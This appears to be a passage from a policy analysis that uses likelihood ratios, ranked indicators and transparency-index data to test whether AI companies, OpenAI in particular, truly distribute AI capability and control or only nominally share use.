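A likelihood ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't help distinguish real distribution from nominal distribution. A ratio above 1 favours real distribution, and one below 1 favours nominal distribution. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio. For example, if the odds of real distribution start at 1 to 1 (50%), an observation with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1 (75%).

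The table works through two cases from even odds. The probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Probability if real | Probability if nominal | Ratio | Belief in real distribution if observed | Belief if found absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service is available in many countries | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Users can continue after a cut-off | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 88% | 25% |

Wide availability is weak evidence that capability is really distributed, because a company that shares only use would also want customers everywhere. Users' ability to continue after a cut-off is much stronger evidence, because few would have it if one provider kept all the capability. The probability of seeing this ability under real distribution is only 0.70, since a country might gain a vote over a model's release without being able to replace the model.

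An indicator's absence can be more informative than its presence. Finding that a service is *not* widely available lowers the belief from 50% to 33%, compared with a one-point rise from finding that it is.

### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the users who can survive a cut-off also have open weights on their own servers, and that this observation would have a ratio of 7 by itself. Multiplying the two ratios gives 49, which raises the belief to 98%. But the downloaded weights are probably the reason the users can continue, so this counts much of the same evidence twice. The correct calculation is

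ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among cases where A is true

Among users who can continue, perhaps 90% have the weights if distribution is real and 80% if it is nominal. The second ratio is then only 1.125, so the combined ratio is 7.9 and the belief that distribution is real rises to 89%.

Nobody has good data on how these indicators overlap. A practical solution is to group the indicators that share a cause and use only the most informative one from each group. User numbers, countries served and low prices all follow from running a large, cheap service, so together they should count as one indicator.

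### The indicators in order of value

The table lists the most diagnostic indicators first. The order is based on how differently each indicator would turn out under real and nominal distribution, which was judged rather than calculated.

| What to measure | If distribution is real | If distribution is nominal | Data source | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside bodies' decisions against a company | Some happen and stand | None happen, or the company reverses them | Board records, court rulings, regulators' orders | Let outsiders win on trivial matters |
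| 2. Independent frontier developers with their own chips | Their number grows | The same few remain | Chip estimates, model tests | Count laboratories that depend on the leaders |
| 3. Cost of losing every provider under one government (the cut-off test) | Falls over several years | Stays high or rises | Trial switches by users | Test users who barely rely on AI |
| 4. Gap between the frontier and independently trained models (release lag, plus the gap in ability) | Shrinks in months and points | Stays the same or grows | Model tests, training dates | Hide the best model, or train on the public tests |
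| 5. Who can vote, amend or sue (claims and votes) | Beneficiaries gain these rights | Only the payments grow | Company charters, stock market filings | Give outsiders seats that insiders can outvote |
| 6. Who owns, runs and can replace local chips (compute sovereignty) | Local organisations do, and still can five years later | Foreign companies do | Export licences, surveys of data centres | Put a local name on a site that others operate |
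| 7. Growth of the leaders' compute compared with the world's | Slower | Faster | Estimates of chip sales and use | Leave rented chips out of the count |
| 8. Concentration of chip ownership (the Herfindahl-Hirschman index) | Falls as newcomers arrive | May also fall, as existing developers buy chips | Chip estimates | Define the market more broadly |
| 9. Money paid or delivered | Often rises | Often rises | Accounts, lists of grants | Announce the same money twice |
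| 10. Users, countries and prices | Wide, cheap use is likely | Wide, cheap use is likely | Company figures, surveys | Count people who tried the service once |

Rulings against a company come first because a company that accepts one gives up some control. But serious disputes are rare, so a few months without one is weak evidence. The second indicator follows most directly from the definition of real distribution, but a new frontier developer may take years to build.

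The best data are on user numbers, which are the least useful indicator. Companies publish them eagerly, and several organisations survey users. Records of what happened when an outside body disagreed with a company would be more useful, but hardly anyone publishes them.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Another way to combine indicators is to build a composite index, which turns many measurements into one or a few scores. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, designed one for power over AI. They treat power as a relationship in which one actor's wishes affect what another does, and divide it into six dimensions, drawing mainly on the political scientist Robert Dahl. The June 2026 order against Anthropic illustrates them:

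- The *bases* of power are the resources an actor can use. The US government had its export control law.
- The *means* are how it uses them, in this case by issuing a directive.
- The *scope* is the set of actions it can influence, such as whom Anthropic serves.
- The *degree* is how much it changes the probability of each action. The order made Anthropic almost certain to suspend access.
- The last two dimensions are the costs to each side. Issuing the order cost the government little compared with what Anthropic stood to lose in sales.

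Kim and colleagues would describe these six dimensions for each relationship between at least four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. Power can run both ways between any two groups, so four groups have 12 relationships and 72 entries. Researchers could then combine an actor's relationships into an overall profile. But budgets and legal powers have no common unit, so Kim and colleagues also allow comparing each dimension separately.

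The 2025 paper contains no scores. It develops the theory, which is only the first of the ten steps that the OECD and the European Commission's research centre recommend for building an index. Kim and colleagues propose using a Delphi process to decide on the indicators and how to treat missing data. In this process, experts answer repeated anonymous surveys and see summaries of one another's views until their answers stabilise.

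Kim and colleagues tentatively judge that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, partly because highly capable models are widely available. Wide availability therefore doesn't prove sharing, since a company with more users also has more people to influence. Treating the technology sector as one actor would hide whether capability is spreading among developers, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index could split the sector into, for example, ten actors.

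An index that combines the indicators needs weights. Changing the weights can change which company ranks higher, even if neither company changes what it does. Suppose company A scores 90 for sharing use and 10 for sharing control, while company B scores 40 and 50. With equal weights, A ranks higher, with 50 to B's 45. If control counts for 70% of the total, B ranks higher, with 47 to A's 34.

A company can sometimes raise its score by withholding data. One that scores 90 for use, 70 for proceeds and 10 for control averages 57. If it hides the figure for control and the index averages the other two, its score rises to 80. Counting the missing figure as zero would give 53, which is unfair to companies that have an innocent reason for not reporting it. Publishing the range of possible scores, from 53 to 87, avoids both problems but makes it harder to rank companies.

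Likelihood ratios also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the probabilities. Their advantage is that a critic can dispute each probability separately, and a strong result on use cannot make up for a lack of evidence on control.

### Testing OpenAI's promise

Altman's April 2026 principles are a good subject for the test because they name the outcome OpenAI wants to avoid. He wrote that power could be held by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or by people "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI prefers the second. OpenAI repeated the pledge to resist concentration in its June policy agenda, as a guide to its work with governments.

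The test assesses whether OpenAI's conduct is producing real or nominal distribution. It starts at even odds and uses one observation from each group of indicators.

**Use.** OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that several kinds of subscriber got access that day, and that developers pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs a quarter as much. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide in October. Both hypotheses predict wide sales, so wide sales don't help us choose between them.

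**Safeguards.** In September OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this ability required stronger safeguards. A responsible company would add them whether or not it meant to share capability, so this observation has a ratio of 1.

**Open weights.** OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched the company's o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). People who downloaded it can keep it, but a company determined to stay ahead could still give away a weaker model. OpenAI also released it eight months before the promise, and it is unclear whether the company has released a newer open-weight model since.

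**Compute.** Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power was growing faster than the world's. OpenAI has also designed its own chip for running models, which it describes in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The chip could make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but it does not add a new frontier developer.

**Outside control.** No outside body is publicly known to have gained lasting power over OpenAI since April. The company delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 when the US government asked, but that was a single informal request.

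| Observation | Probability if real | Probability if nominal | Ratio | Belief in real distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 50% |
| OpenAI sells its models widely | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Astra has extra safeguards | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 51% |
| OpenAI offers an older open-weight model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 58% |
| Its compute grows faster than the world's | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 48% |
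| No outside body has gained a lasting power over it | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Cost of a cut-off to its customers | Unknown | Unknown | Not used | 37% |
| How long its staff use models before release | Unknown | Unknown | Not used | 37% |
| Who controls the data centres it plans with other countries, once they are running | Unknown | Unknown | Not used | 37% |

The result leans slightly towards nominal distribution. The probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation treats the five groups as independent, which is only roughly true. The evidence also covers less than eight months, and OpenAI would need longer than that to set up a serious outside body. The evidence should not settle an argument between someone who started out 80% confident in OpenAI and someone who started at 20%, because it would only move them to 70% and 13%.

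The test concerns OpenAI's promise, not the whole industry. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model scored only three points below the best closed one, at 60% of the price. OpenAI's customers may therefore have an alternative, which is good evidence that capability is spreading. But OpenAI should get little credit for models its competitors published.

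### What would change the result

The result would change most if OpenAI gave a named outside body the final say over a major decision, the body ruled against the company, and the ruling stood. The probability of this might be 0.30 if distribution is real and 0.02 if it is nominal, a ratio of 15. Replacing the last ratio in the calculation with this one would raise the probability that distribution is real from 37% to 93%.

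If an auditor ran a cut-off trial and found that most of a random sample of organisations could continue without OpenAI's services, because of models or equipment that OpenAI had helped them obtain, the earlier ratio of 7 would apply and the belief would rise to 76%. If the trial found that they could not continue, the belief would fall to 13%. Both figures leave out the open-weights observation, which the trial should replace rather than add to, because both concern what users can keep.

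If ChatGPT's audience doubled, the result would stay at about 37%, because even a very large rise in use would be just as likely if OpenAI kept all the capability as if it shared it.

### Gaming the indicators

People who know how they will be measured can raise their scores without improving what the scores stand for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the problem. This latest edition of the index scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public information. The companies' own reports scored about twice as high on average.

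That gap is not necessarily gaming, since companies that wrote reports released facts nobody else could have found, and those that declined may be more secretive. It was smaller, at 4.6 points against 3.5, on six indicators that required something already public, such as a list of changes to the model. But almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the researchers' sample answers, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The answers may be accurate, but they show that a company can quickly learn what earns a point.

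The word "open" is easy to abuse. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. For gpt-oss, the European Open Source AI Index lists an open licence for the weights only. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Licences also differ. Meta's Llama licence requires services with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, but gpt-oss has no such limit, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* points out.

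Recording whether recipients can run a model, change it and train a comparable one themselves is more useful than counting "open" models, which treats them all as equal. An auditor can make cut-off trials harder to game by choosing the customers at random and not announcing in advance which function will stop.

### Trends and levels

The transparency index also shows that a trend can mislead. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers graded a different set of companies and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that they deliberately made several others stricter. Of the nine companies graded in both years, seven scored lower, though this comparison corrects only for the change in companies. The clearest evidence comes from individual answers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as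 its compute provider in 2024 but named none in 2025.

An assessment should give both the starting level of concentration and the change since the promise, because neither is enough to show real distribution. If five equal developers have dominated a market for ten years, the market is less concentrated than a monopoly, but capability has not spread. A company whose share of frontier compute falls from 90% to 80% can still refuse access to almost everyone.

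### New holders who depend on old ones

Counting developers can overstate how many hold capability independently. When six of eight developers rent their chips from the same cloud company, only two could continue if that company refused to serve them. A simple correction is to count the developers that would remain if the largest supplier were lost. An assessor should repeat this count for chips, cloud services and training data, because a developer can be independent in one and dependent in another.

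Distribution services can also hide dependence. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. Customers could choose among developers, but they reached all of them through one company, which the payments firm Stripe agreed to buy that month. A customer who also has a direct contract with another host would be safer.

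Running an open model without help is often expensive. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing and other infrastructure, the most common answer. Some of these developers will rent infrastructure from the same large companies whose closed models they wanted to avoid.

### Secrecy and the disclosures that would help most

Companies disclose least about the subjects that matter most for this test. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, told Wan and colleagues how much compute they used to train their main models. OpenAI, which scored 35 overall, and Anthropic both received zero on every compute indicator. On average, companies scored 25% for data on how people use their models and 29% for information about the models' impact. These scores cover models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3,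 so they may not match current practice.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Google told the researchers that disclosing exact training compute, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and make its models easier to reverse-engineer. Still, a company with figures that support its promise has a reason to publish them. If silence has a probability of 0.80 under real distribution and 0.95 under nominal distribution, OpenAI's silence lowers its result from 37% to 33%. A larger reduction would be hard to justify while competitors are equally silent.

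A high transparency score would not prove that a company shares control. One of the 100 indicators covers whether an internal or external body reviews important issues before release, so a company could earn the point with a committee of its own staff. Disclosure makes the test possible, but the disclosed information must also show that someone outside the company can make decisions.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend asking who needs a disclosure and which decision it would inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which published the recommendations the article discusses, but the question is a good way to choose among possible disclosures. Five would help most, starting with the ones that could change the result most:

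1. *A record of outside decisions.* Companies would list each time a regulator, trust or other outside body objected to a plan, and what happened next. Citizens and legislators could see whether a promised check works.
2. *Independent cut-off trials.* Customers and governments would learn what they could keep running, and at what cost.
3. *Dates of training, internal use and release.* Regulators could measure the full release lag.
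4. *Decisions on restricted access.* Companies would publish the numbers of applications and refusals. Only Amazon and IBM told Wan and colleagues how many users had special access.
5. *Training compute for each model.* Researchers could measure the distance between the leaders and everyone else without relying on estimates.

The last of these is the easiest to start with. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know the figure and could publish it right away. She quotes Altman's wish to be "extremely transparent" and Amodei's statement that "the public deserves to know what is going on". If an exact number would reveal too much, a company could round it or give the exact figure to an auditor.

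Private disclosure cannot fully replace publication. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to recipients in private. A government that sees a company's figures can act on them, but a foreign customer who could lose access cannot check whether the government did. An auditor could keep the sensitive details private and publish each trial's result, the method and a list of what the company refused to show.
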